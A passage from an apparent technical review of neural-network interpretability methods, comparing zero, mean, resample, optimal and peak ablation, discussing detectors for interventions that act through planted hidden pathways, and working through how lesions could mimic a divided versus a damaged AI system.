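is above zero, and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs. These two activations therefore never affect the decision. If all four activations are 1, y is 1. Now suppose a researcher replaces h₂ with 3, its value on another input. This makes y equal to −1 and reverses the decision. The researcher would conclude that the network decides by consulting h₂, when under natural conditions h₁ cancels it every time. Grant and colleagues think that exact cancellations like this are unlikely in practical models. Approximate ones may be more common, but the example doesn't tell us how common.

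An intervention may also pass every test in one setting and fail in another. In an extended version of the three-unit network, a number from the context is added to the evidence for a third answer, "C". After the intervention described above, the network answers "A" when this number is below 0.75 and "C" when it is higher. Without the intervention, no value below 1 could produce "C". A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a lesion of self-report could seem to have no side effects on one set of questions but produce strange answers on another. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they move the network outside its natural states, but acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

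Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a way for researchers to activate hidden pathways by accident. It needs two directions in a component's activation space. One is disconnected, meaning that it differs between two prompts but nothing later in the network reads it. The other is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Neither direction does anything on these prompts in the intact network. Suppose a researcher swaps activity along the diagonal between them,

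v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2.

If the prompts differ by 8 along the disconnected direction, they differ by 8/√2 along v. Moving the state that far along v shifts it by 4 along both the disconnected and dormant directions. The shift along the disconnected direction has no effect, but the shift along the dormant direction pushes the output towards the other prompt's answer, so the researcher appears to have found where the model stores the relevant fact.

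Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in the task about Mary, John and the store. They used training to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that exchange information. Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice.

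Some surprisingly strong effects may simply reflect a search that rewards large effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines cases in which replacing a learned part of a state changes the output more than replacing the whole state does. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In a small model judging a film review, replacing the part of the state along one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Most of the excess disappeared when the direction was trained to match the whole state's effect instead of to produce the largest effect possible. Searching for the direction whose removal does the most damage also rewards large effects, so it could exaggerate that direction's importance in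 a similar way.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

Methods for detecting hidden pathways are hard to test because nobody knows which interventions in an ordinary model use them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways themselves. They used four language models ranging from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They made 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, some with no planted pathway.

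In the two main tasks, the models continued phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each altered model contained 24 planted units. A unit fired only if activity along a chosen direction exceeded its highest value on any test prompt by some margin. Without an intervention, the units therefore never fired on those prompts and left the model's decisions unchanged. Once an intervention pushed activity past that limit, the units could influence the answer.

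The planted units acted on the answer in four ways:

- Silent pathways write directly to the output through new units.
- Hijacking pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons, but never push any of them outside its natural range.

Liu and Chen could find out why any intervention had worked by switching the pathways off. They counted an intervention as successful if it made the model give the other prompt's answer, and as a wrong-mechanism success if that answer changed back when they switched the pathways off.

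### Why distance from natural states was a poor guide

The obvious warning sign is an altered state that lies far from any natural one. Liu and Chen measured the distance from each altered state to its nearest natural neighbour and to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest neighbours. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success lies farther away than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

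On the pronoun task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

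A more basic problem is that distance can't show whether a departure is harmless or pernicious. In a small artificial network, a threshold on nearest-neighbour distance that caught 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged about 95% of the harmless ones.

Grant and colleagues had proposed a more careful test. It finds the part of an altered state that falls outside nearby natural states, adds that part to many other natural states, and checks whether the output changes. It flagged only 4% of the harmless cases in the artificial network, but its scores in the language models ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, depending on the model, task and pathway. The test checks whether the unnatural part can ever affect the output, not whether it produced a particular answer.

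### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own detector looks at what happens after the intervention. It works in four steps:

1. Run the intact model on natural prompts, and record the range of each later MLP neuron separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Make the intervention and note which answer the model gives.
3. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for natural prompts with that answer.
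4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. It is L after the intervention and L′ when the neurons are also held in range. The Hidden-Pathway Contribution is the amount by which holding them in range weakens the preference, divided by the typical strength of preference on natural prompts. If L is 5, L′ is 1 and a typical preference is 4, the score is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so the unnatural activity contributed as much as a typical preference. The score is 0 if holding the neurons in range strengthens the preference, or if the departure doesn't change activity in later layers.

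For the silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, this detector scored an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. These scores are less impressive than they look because a silent unit's natural range is zero, so holding it in range switches it off, which is also how Liu and Chen decided which successes were wrong. They treat these three kinds of pathway as a check that the method works when unnatural activity is visible in individual neurons.

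The in-range pathways are the harder test. The detector scored only between 0.39 and 0.70 on them in the three larger models, and in GPT-2 small it scored 0.94 on the verb task but 0.54 on the pronoun task. The circle shows why these pathways are hard to detect. Holding each neuron within its range keeps the state inside a box around the natural states, but the corners of the box lie outside the circle, so a pathway can work through the corners without taking any neuron out of range.

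Liu and Chen therefore tried moving each later layer's activity onto a surface fitted through nearby natural activity before holding the neurons in range. This raised the scores on in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen2.5-7B's verb task. On the pronoun task, it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B, where no detector they tried was reliably better than chance. They consider the in-range case unsolved.

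The numbers are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one detector's score fell from 0.72 to 0.51, so they report averages over many configurations.

### How often do hidden pathways matter in ordinary models?

Interventions found by training were especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes came from these pathways when they were silent, hijacking or distributed. Training rewarded the search for changing the answer, and the planted route was often easier. When Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, it still had some successes, and most of those on the pronoun task came from planted pathways.

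Liu and Chen also ran the detector on models without planted pathways, and counted a success as suspicious if its score was above 1. For standard interventions, no more than 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model or task, and none were suspicious when they copied a whole state from one prompt to another. The exception was the restricted form of alignment search in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task were suspicious in one version and 47 of 155 in another. These models have no planted pathway to switch off, so Liu and Chen can't confirm that the suspicious successes used a route that is normally inactive.

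The low rates in the other cases are only partly reassuring. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism if individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% if they did not. If ordinary models contain pathways that keep neurons within their ranges, this check would miss nearly all of them.

### From patching to ablation

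These results all come from patching, steering and alignment search. Liu and Chen did not set components to zero, to their means or to values from random inputs. The closest they came to ablation was copying a whole state from a paired prompt, which is a counterfactual replacement. Applying their results to lesions is therefore an inference, and some parts of it are safer than others.

Distance at the lesioned component can't show whether later computation has gone wrong, because it doesn't distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones. It is less clear whether distance would point in the wrong direction after an ablation. Liu and Chen found that it did among successful interventions, but a lesion has no target answer, so it can't succeed in that sense. When they included failed interventions and used distance from the fitted surface to identify those that got more than half of their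 preference from a planted pathway, it scored between 0.53 and 0.84. Distance might therefore be a moderately useful warning in ablation experiments, but they did not test this.

Hidden-Pathway Contribution would also need changes before researchers could use it on lesions of self-report. It compares the lesioned model with natural runs that gave the same answer, but a damaged model may give an answer the intact model never gives. It examines only MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention or an earlier token. Liu and Chen also warn that later layers may compensate when a researcher holds neurons in range, which would distort the score. A practical first version might use questions with two fixed answers, such as whether the model is confident, since the method already works with such choices.

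### Keeping interventions close to natural states

Several groups have tried to prevent unnatural states instead of detecting them afterwards. Grant and colleagues use an extra training objective called the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose an intervention should produce a state that represents a particular combination of facts. The researcher collects natural states in which the model represents that combination, averages them to get a target t, and penalises the altered state s for being far from it:

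loss = ½‖s − t‖² − ½cos(s, t)

The first term of the loss measures distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Adding a small amount of this loss to alignment search on a language model with 7 billion parameters moved the altered states closer to natural ones and kept the intervention as accurate as before. In an artificial task, alignments trained with this loss also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Across 30 training runs, those that departed further from natural states did worse on new classes.

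Grant and colleagues point out that their loss reduces all departures from natural states, including harmless ones, and that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. The loss's target may also be a problem, because it is an average of natural states, and such an average isn't always natural. Mean ablation carries the same risk. In Grant and colleagues' three-unit network, the two natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output 0 for this average, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

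Another approach is to learn what natural activity looks like. Liu and Chen describe work by Luo and colleagues, who trained a generative model on a language model's activations and used it to move steered states back towards natural ones. This corrects the state only where the intervention is made, so it doesn't directly check what later layers do with the corrected state.

In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen penalised alignment search whenever later MLP activity moved away from natural activity for the intended answer. On the pronoun task, with the three kinds of pathway visible in individual neurons, the penalty cut the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty could steer the search towards the model's own mechanism only when that mechanism was available. When Liu and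 Chen blocked the directions that carried the genuine signal, the penalty reduced the number of false successes, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still depended on planted pathways.

With ablation, a correction towards natural states can also undo the lesion. Suppose a researcher sets the toy component to 10 to remove the information about the turn, while its twin still outputs 11. The natural combinations are 9 with 9 and 11 with 11. The second is closer, so a correction to the nearest natural state would restore the information the researcher had removed. Changing both components together avoids the mismatch, but it enlarges the lesion, and the researcher can no longer attribute its effects to one component. When a network holds the same information in several places, a lesion that removes only one copy leaves an unnatural combination.

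## How much of the measured damage comes from the replacement value?

An ablated network can fail because it lacks information it needs, or because the replacement value gives it false information. Li and Janson call the first effect "deletion" and the second "spoofing". Researchers who ablate a component usually want to measure deletion, because it reflects what the component contributed, while spoofing depends on the replacement value.

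Spoofing takes two forms. The replacement can make the network treat one input as another, as when resampling turns "left" into "right" in the toy network. It can also contradict other components' information about the same input, as when the toy component outputs 9 while its twin outputs 11. Such conflicts can make later activations incoherent.

Li and Janson illustrate the first form with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and uses one component to tell them apart. If a researcher replaces the component's value with its value for the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite, even though losing the information could have left it only undecided between the two labels.

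A state can be off-distribution without spoofing, because later computation may treat the replacement and the original alike. Spoofing can also happen in a natural state. If a researcher changed both twins from 9 to 11, the network would be in the ordinary state for a right turn while reading about a left turn. Li and Janson add that the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly every ablation produces a combination that never occurs naturally. Asking how much of the damage comes from spoofing is therefore more useful than asking whether the lesion took the network off-distribution.

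### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson's method starts from a question: what is the best performance the model could have achieved without the component? Optimal ablation replaces the component's activation with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

X is an input from the task, E is the average over such inputs, and L measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for L. It is 0 when the two predictions match and becomes large when the ablated model gives a low probability to an answer the intact model favoured. Because L compares the ablated model with the intact model rather than with the correct answers, a change that improves the model's answers still counts as a loss.

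There is no general formula for a*. Li and Janson start at the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent, in small steps that each reduce the loss on a batch of examples. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same procedure with batches of 20 and at most 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples has not improved for 150 steps.

The mean is already the best constant if everything after the component is linear and L is the squared difference between outputs. In other cases it may not be. Suppose right turns are three times as common as left turns in the toy network, and a logistic curve converts the left–right reader's output into a probability, so that +1 gives 99% for "right" and −1 gives 1%. The mean activation is 10.5, which makes the network 91% confident in "right" on every trial. The optimal constant is about 10.23, which makes it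 74.5% confident. That is the intact network's average probability of "right", and so the best hedge. The average losses are:

| Replacement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 34.2 |
| Resample | 1.69 |
| Mean | 0.63 |
| Optimal | 0.51 |

All four methods remove the same information about the turn. Removing it need not cause more than 0.51 of damage, so spoofing accounts for the rest, which is about 18% of the damage from mean ablation, 70% from resampling and over 98% from zeroing.

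### Why no total ablation can do better

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller loss than optimal ablation. The proof has four steps:

1. A total ablation replaces the activation with some value A that is independent of the input X. A may be random, as in resampling, or always the same.
2. Let g(a) be the average loss from using the value a on every input.
3. Because A is independent of X, the inputs that receive a given value are no different on average from the rest. The method's loss is therefore the average of g(A).
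4. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, and g is lowest at a*. The method's loss is therefore at least g(a*).

In the toy network, the measured damage is 3.38 when the replacement value is 9 on every trial and 1.13 when it is 11 on every trial. Resampling uses 9 a quarter of the time and 11 otherwise, so its damage is 1.69, the weighted average of the two.

The third step fails for counterfactual replacement, because the replacement value depends on the input. The guarantee also holds only for the loss and the inputs that define a*. Another constant might give better accuracy or do less harm on another task. Gradient descent may also stop before it reaches the minimum, and the measured loss then overstates the damage done by the best constant.

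### The split in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson measured how much of the damage came from deletion and how much from spoofing on the sentences about Mary, John and the store. They ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn, using six kinds of replacement. They did not ablate the padding token at the start of each text because it is the same for every input, so the zero-ablation figures exclude any damage from disturbing an attention sink there.

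| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the loss from zero ablation, 67% of the loss from mean ablation and 82% of the loss from resampling could have been avoided without giving the model any more information about the input. The gap is wider on average, with optimal ablation's loss about 6% of zero ablation's and 9% of mean ablation's.

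The rank correlations compare how each method orders the 156 components by importance. Li and Janson use counterfactual replacement as the reference because it usually causes few conflicts with the rest of the network. Optimal ablation's ranking is closest to the counterfactual one, and zero ablation's is furthest from it. A researcher who used zero ablation to choose which heads to study would therefore often choose different heads than one who used counterfactual replacement.

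Agreement with counterfactual replacement is only moderate evidence that optimal ablation isolates deletion, because counterfactual replacement can spoof too. Li and Janson point out in a conference presentation that counterfactual replacement removes less information than optimal ablation but causes a higher loss, so missing information can't explain the difference. The counterfactual loss was over eight times as large on average but similar for the median component, so much of the average must come from components on which the two methods disagree.

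GPT-2 small dates from 2019, and these figures come from one task. *MIB* uses optimal constants to search for circuits, the sets of components and connections that perform a task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also uses optimal constants, to test whether circuits reproduce a model's errors. It reports better agreement with the full model for some circuits that complete documentation in computer code, but large gaps remained on the Mary and John task. We can't tell from either result whether spoofing accounts for a similar share of the damage to single components in a recent large model.

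### What counts as losing a component?

The part of a loss above the optimal-ablation figure can't come from missing information about the input, because the best constant doesn't carry any either. Treating the median component's zero-ablation loss as the value of its information would overstate that value at least ninefold.

The loss that remains under optimal ablation may still include some spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component always sends a strong, exact signal, there may be no value that later layers can treat as "unknown". The toy reader happens to treat 10 as neutral. If it responded sensibly to 9 and 11 but erratically to everything in between, every constant would either favour one direction or produce an erratic response.

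One could also disagree about what the component contributed. The scaling reader needs the component's average of 10, so zeroing the component ruins the toll. Li and Janson would count this damage as spoofing, since a constant of 10 avoids it without any information about the input. One could reply that the intact component supplied the 10, so losing it is part of losing the component. Both descriptions fit the measurements. Li and Janson's seems more useful for a claim about which information reached a report, because a fixed number can't carry a particular memory or judgement.

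Much of what attention heads supply may be constant in this sense. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) removed parts of GPT-2 small while it predicted the last letter of acronyms such as CEO. They worked backwards from the last layer and permanently removed a component if its removal changed the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. When they replaced components with zeros, they could make the model up to 20% smaller before accuracy fell sharply to 0. With means, they made it 33% smaller and kept 100% accuracy on the test examples. That version kept all its MLP layers but only 2 of its 144 attention heads, so the outputs of the other 142 could be replaced with fixed values for this task.

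### Can the best constant hide a real dependence?

Optimal ablation has its own bias because it favors values that preserve the output, whether or not those values are natural. Li and Janson restrict an attention head's constant to the directions the head can write along, but the constant can still lie outside the head's usual range in those directions.

Suppose the toy network normally reads the turn from a, but also has a spare unit that takes over whenever a is above 15 and reads the turn from c instead. The search could set a to 16, activate the spare unit and get every answer right. The optimal-ablation loss would be 0, even though every answer in the intact network depended on a. This is a case of pernicious divergence, because the network now gets its answers through a unit it doesn't normally use.

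Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model had not been using for the task. They think this is unlikely when the task is complex, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. However, in Liu and Chen's experiments, interventions found by training often worked through planted pathways when these were available. GPT-2 small also has backup heads that nobody planted, which take over on the Mary and John task when the heads that normally supply the name stop working.

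*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests ways of finding these backup heads. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A ranking that takes account of what happens when other heads are ablated too scored between 0.941 and 0.974, regardless of the replacement value. Which heads were ablated together therefore mattered more than what replaced them. A better replacement value wouldn't solve this problem, because a head can look unimportant while its backup is intact.

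A large optimal-ablation loss is therefore stronger evidence than a small one. If a model can't answer questions about its own confidence even with the best constant for those questions, a badly chosen replacement probably isn't the reason. If it still answers them well, the component may be irrelevant, or the constant may have activated another route. Researchers could check whether the constant falls within the component's normal range and whether it also works on questions they didn't use to find it.

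A network can also be trained in advance to recognise a missing component. Dropout randomly sets activations to 0 during training, so later layers learn to treat 0 as a sign that a component carries no information. Zero ablation then measures deletion fairly accurately. But retraining with dropout produces a different model and encourages it to store the same information in several places. Li and Janson expect this redundancy to make each part look less important and the model harder to analyse.

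### Peak ablation

Optimal ablation needs a separate search for each component or group of components. Peak ablation, proposed by Pochinkov and colleagues, takes less computation. It replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value, which they find by sorting past activations into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest one. They reason that a neuron has a default value, which it takes when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Ablation then does a fixed amount of damage by removing information, plus further damage that grows as the replacement moves away from the default. This is close to the distinction between deletion and spoofing, although they describe the second kind of damage as noise.

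They tested the idea by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons in several models, including Mistral 7B, a vision transformer that classifies images, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. With half of these neurons ablated, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Replacement | Mistral 7B | Vision transformer | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
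| Mean | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Activations from random inputs | 17.9 to 27.0 | 39.3 | 16.1 to 24.8 |

Peak ablation did slightly better than the other constants in the two language models, and there was no significant difference in the vision transformer. The order changed when 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa were ablated. Accuracy was then 6.4% with peaks, 10.5% with means and 11.2% with zeros, and replacements from random tokens gave a lower loss than any of the constants.

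These models are all from 2023 or earlier. The three constants gave similar results partly because most of the neurons' activations cluster around zero. Peak ablation also bases the replacement only on a neuron's usual activation, not on how later layers use the replacement, so a neuron's most common value could still be misleading on a particular task.

### Conclusions that change with the method

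Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the circuit can still do the task alone. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness. On the Mary and John task, the usual measure is

faithfulness = 100 × (ablated model's preference for the right name) / (intact model's preference)

where the preference is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. A result of 100% means the circuit alone favours the right name as strongly as the whole model does. A negative result means that it favours the wrong name.

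Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87% when they replaced each component outside it with its mean. Miller and colleagues varied the details of this test. Resampling generally gave lower scores than mean ablation, and replacing individual connections outside the circuit gave higher scores than replacing whole components. In the version that best matched the circuit as Wang and colleagues had described it, the median score was well over 100%. Averaging the preferences before dividing also gave lower scores than dividing for each sentence and then averaging.

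The averages hid large differences between sentences. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the intact model has almost no preference, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues suggest that a circuit with an average near 100% may have some scores far above 100% and others below 0. In a study of self-report, an average could similarly hide that a model becomes overconfident on some questions and reverses its answers on others.

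Miller and colleagues' clearest example is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which sport a famous player plays. The model has to choose between football, baseball and basketball. When they replaced everything in the model with mean activations, it chose correctly about 33% of the time, as it would by guessing. When they used activations from another prompt instead, accuracy was 0%, because the other prompt always named a player of a different sport. The circuit on its own also scored 0% under this kind of resampling, but did much better under mean ablation.

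A score of 0% on a three-way choice is evidence of false information, since a model with no information about the sport would sometimes be right. The score also depends on how the researchers chose the donors. If they had chosen at random from equal numbers of players in each sport, a third of the donors would have played the right sport. Miller and colleagues add that the 0% score doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the sport and did not claim to have found the whole circuit.

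The replacement can also affect where a mechanism appears to be. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restore one part of the network at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability returns. Li and Janson did this on GPT-2 XL, using either random noise or an optimised constant to corrupt the subject. They restored attention layers five at a time at the sentence's last token. With noise, the largest recovery was 20.2%, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 averaged 7.0%. With the constant, recovery peaked at 42.6% for layers 30 to 34, and the groups centred on layers 15 to 23 averaged 1.7%. Recovery was therefore more concentrated with the constant, although the higher peak may be partly due to the search, which chose each constant to maximise recovery.

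An independent researcher found a larger disagreement between zero and mean ablation while studying a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated words. Zeroing one attention head reduced the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head drove it. Replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. The two methods agreed on another head, where both reduced a different feature's activity by about 30%.

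This is one researcher's result on one feature in one layer, without a resampling test. It also doesn't establish why zero and mean ablation gave different results. The zero may have disturbed later computation, or the feature may have relied on the head's average output. The researcher calculated the mean from test sequences that all contained a repetition, so the mean may also have kept part of the signal the feature responds to.

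Larger experiments have found similar reversals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether circuits work better on the kind of input used to find them. The circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on those inputs in every model when resampling was used. The advantage was not significant in any model with mean ablation, and it disappeared or reversed with zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from real specialisation. The mean-ablation result is harder to interpret because the baseline, a set of shared components, almost never gave the right answer in the larger models.

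Zeroing can also make a circuit look better than expected. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, kept eight small components of a language model at one token, zeroed all the others there, and found that the model still predicted the same next word. It never did so in 115 attempts with eight random components. In an intact model, many components push against the word it predicts, and across 18 models this opposition was typically seven times as large as the net push towards the word. Zeroing components removes their opposition as well as their support, which may make it easier for the few that remain to produce the same prediction. Whether zeros exaggerate damage therefore depends partly on whether the researcher is removing a circuit or isolating it.

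### When disagreement is not an error

Two ablation methods can disagree because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer. Instead of training it, they used a tool that converts a simple program into weights, so they knew exactly how the model worked. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x".

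One connection in this model carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every string. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit, but resampling replaces it with identical information from another string, so the connection seems unnecessary. An earlier study had defined the correct circuit using zeros but searched for it with methods based on resampling, and the searches appeared to perform poorly. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct circuit, and made all the searches work on individual connections, the searches recovered the circuit perfectly.

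Both circuits are valid, but one includes everything needed to do the task from scratch, while the other includes only what is needed to distinguish one string from another. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a task by itself, because the ablation method determines which parts of the problem the circuit has to solve. On the Mary and John task, ablating with zeros tests for both the mechanism that decides to output a name and the one that chooses which name, while ablating with means calculated from similar sentences tests only for the second.

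This explains some disagreements but not all of them. A researcher may want to know whether a component supplies the sport a player plays, but the 0% score measures what happens when the component carries the wrong sport. The result is a mistake only if the researcher reports it as the effect of missing information. The same applies to lesions of self-report. Suppose a researcher inserts activations from a question the model answered confidently, and the model then reports confidence about a question on which it was unsure. The experiment shows that those activations can influence the report, but not what the model would report without them.

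Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a language model that had learned from examples to add 1 to every sum, so that 2 + 2 becomes 5. The researchers ablated the attention heads they believed were responsible, using either zeros, means from 100 ordinary sums, or activations from a matching ordinary sum. With each replacement, the model gave the ordinary answer 100% of the time. General confusion is a poor explanation, because a confused model would be unlikely to get every sum right, especially with three such different replacements.

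## What results would separate a disconnected system from a damaged one?

A hypothetical AI system has two cameras. The left camera sees lamps A and B, the right camera sees lamps C and D, and each lamp is red or green at random. The intact system can name the colour of any lamp and say whether any two lamps match. A researcher then ablates a component that may link the processing of the two cameras. If this cleanly disconnects the system, the system can still name all four colours but can no longer say whether A matches C. A system that is damaged but not divided may also get that question wrong, and each standard ablation method can make such damage look like a division.

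### How each replacement can imitate division

Li and Janson measured losses on ordinary tasks and did not study divided reports, so the imitations described here are inferences from how the methods work, not experimental findings.

Zero ablation can cause a collapse if later layers rely on the component's average output, because replacing that output with zero disrupts computations unrelated to the lamps. Comparisons may then fall to chance while the system still gets some single colours right, since a question about two colours gives it more chances to fail than a question about one.

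Zero ablation can also make a system contradict itself. A system as unstable as the small Shakespeare model that Fahradyan and colleagues lesioned might answer "red" when asked the colour of lamp A and "yes" when asked if lamp A is green. A researcher could mistake this for two reporters with different information. Asking each question in several wordings would help tell the difference. Two reporters that each answered some of the questions should each stay consistent across wordings, whereas an unstable system's contradictions should change with small changes in wording.

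Mean ablation is more likely to produce bland answers. Suppose the component carries the colour of lamp C, with one value for red and another for green. The mean lies between them, so the system may name the same colour on every trial or say that it can't tell. The ablation may have deleted the only copy of the colour, even though it looks as if the reporting system has just lost access to it. If the colour has survived elsewhere in the system, it should still influence something else the system does, such as moving a pointer towards a red lamp.

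Resample ablation gives the altered component a colour from another trial. Suppose lamps A and C are both red, but C was green in the other trial. If a second, unaltered component also carries C's colour, the network now contains both "green" and "red" for C. The system might use the altered component to name C's colour and the unaltered one to compare C with A. It would then report that A is red, that C is green and that the two lamps match. These answers seem to come from two sources that don't share information, but the researcher inserted the "green" that makes them conflict.

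This imitation is fairly easy to detect, because the researcher knows which donor each trial used. If the system's reports of C match the current trial about half the time and the donor trial nearly always, the lesion has replaced one content with another without disconnecting anything.

### What the two hypotheses predict

The two hypotheses make different predictions about five kinds of test:

| Test | Clean disconnection | Generic degradation |
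|---|---|---|
| Naming one lamp | Nearly as good as before, for all four lamps | Worse for most or all lamps |
| Comparing lamps across cameras | At chance | Worse, by roughly as much as the errors in naming predict |
| Comparing two lamps on one camera | Nearly as good as before | Worse, by about as much as across cameras |
| Unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic | Nearly as good as before | Worse on many of them |
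| Fluency | Unchanged | Often worse, but may survive mild damage |

Fluency is the least informative of these. Garbled answers count against a clean disconnection, but fluent answers don't rule out damage, because a model can keep producing grammatical sentences after losing much of its ability to reason.

Most real lesions will probably fall between the two columns, because the same lesion can cut a connection and do general damage. A researcher then needs to know whether comparisons across cameras have worsened more than the general damage would explain. This was easy to see in He and Wu's model with one shared channel, because shutting the channel barely affected the questions that needed only one set of records. When single reports have also become much worse, the researcher has to calculate how much the general damage alone would worsen the comparisons.

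### How accurate should comparisons be?

Suppose the damaged system names lamp A correctly with probability p and lamp C with probability q, and its errors on the two lamps are independent. Suppose also that it decides whether they match by comparing the two colours it would have reported, and makes no further mistakes in doing so. It will be right if it has both colours right. It will also be right if it has both wrong, because swapping both colours doesn't change whether they match. The probability of a correct judgement is therefore

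pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If two yes-or-no reports are each 97% accurate and their errors are independent, the probability that they agree is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03, or about 0.94. If each is 75% accurate, the probability is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625.

Comparisons deteriorate faster than single reports, as we can see by rewriting the formula in terms of how far each accuracy is above the 50% that guessing would give:

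accuracy of comparison − ½ = 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

A system whose reports are 75% accurate is halfway between guessing and perfection on each lamp, but only a quarter of the way on comparisons. The gap is even more misleading after heavier damage:

| Accuracy on each lamp | Expected accuracy on comparisons |
|---|---|
| 97% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 75% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 52% |

A system that names each lamp correctly 60% of the time will therefore seem to have lost the ability to compare them, even though nothing has been disconnected. More testing would help only slowly, because with 2,500 trials the standard error on a score near 50% is still one percentage point, so 52% would be just two standard errors above chance.

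The assumption of independent errors also matters more after heavy damage. Comparisons will be more accurate than the formula predicts if the system tends to get both lamps wrong on the same trials, and less accurate if its errors rarely coincide. However the errors are related, the system must get both colours right on at least a fraction p + q − 1 of trials. This guarantees at least 94% accuracy on comparisons when both reports are 97% accurate, but only 50%, no better than guessing, when both are 75% accurate. A failed comparison is therefore good evidence of disconnection only if the single reports remain very accurate.

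The same-or-different question is useful because knowing only one lamp's colour doesn't help answer it. If the researcher instead asks whether A and C are both red, a system that always says "no" will be right 75% of the time, and so will one that sees only lamp A and guesses whenever A is red. A disconnected system could therefore score 75% and appear to have kept some ability to combine the colours.

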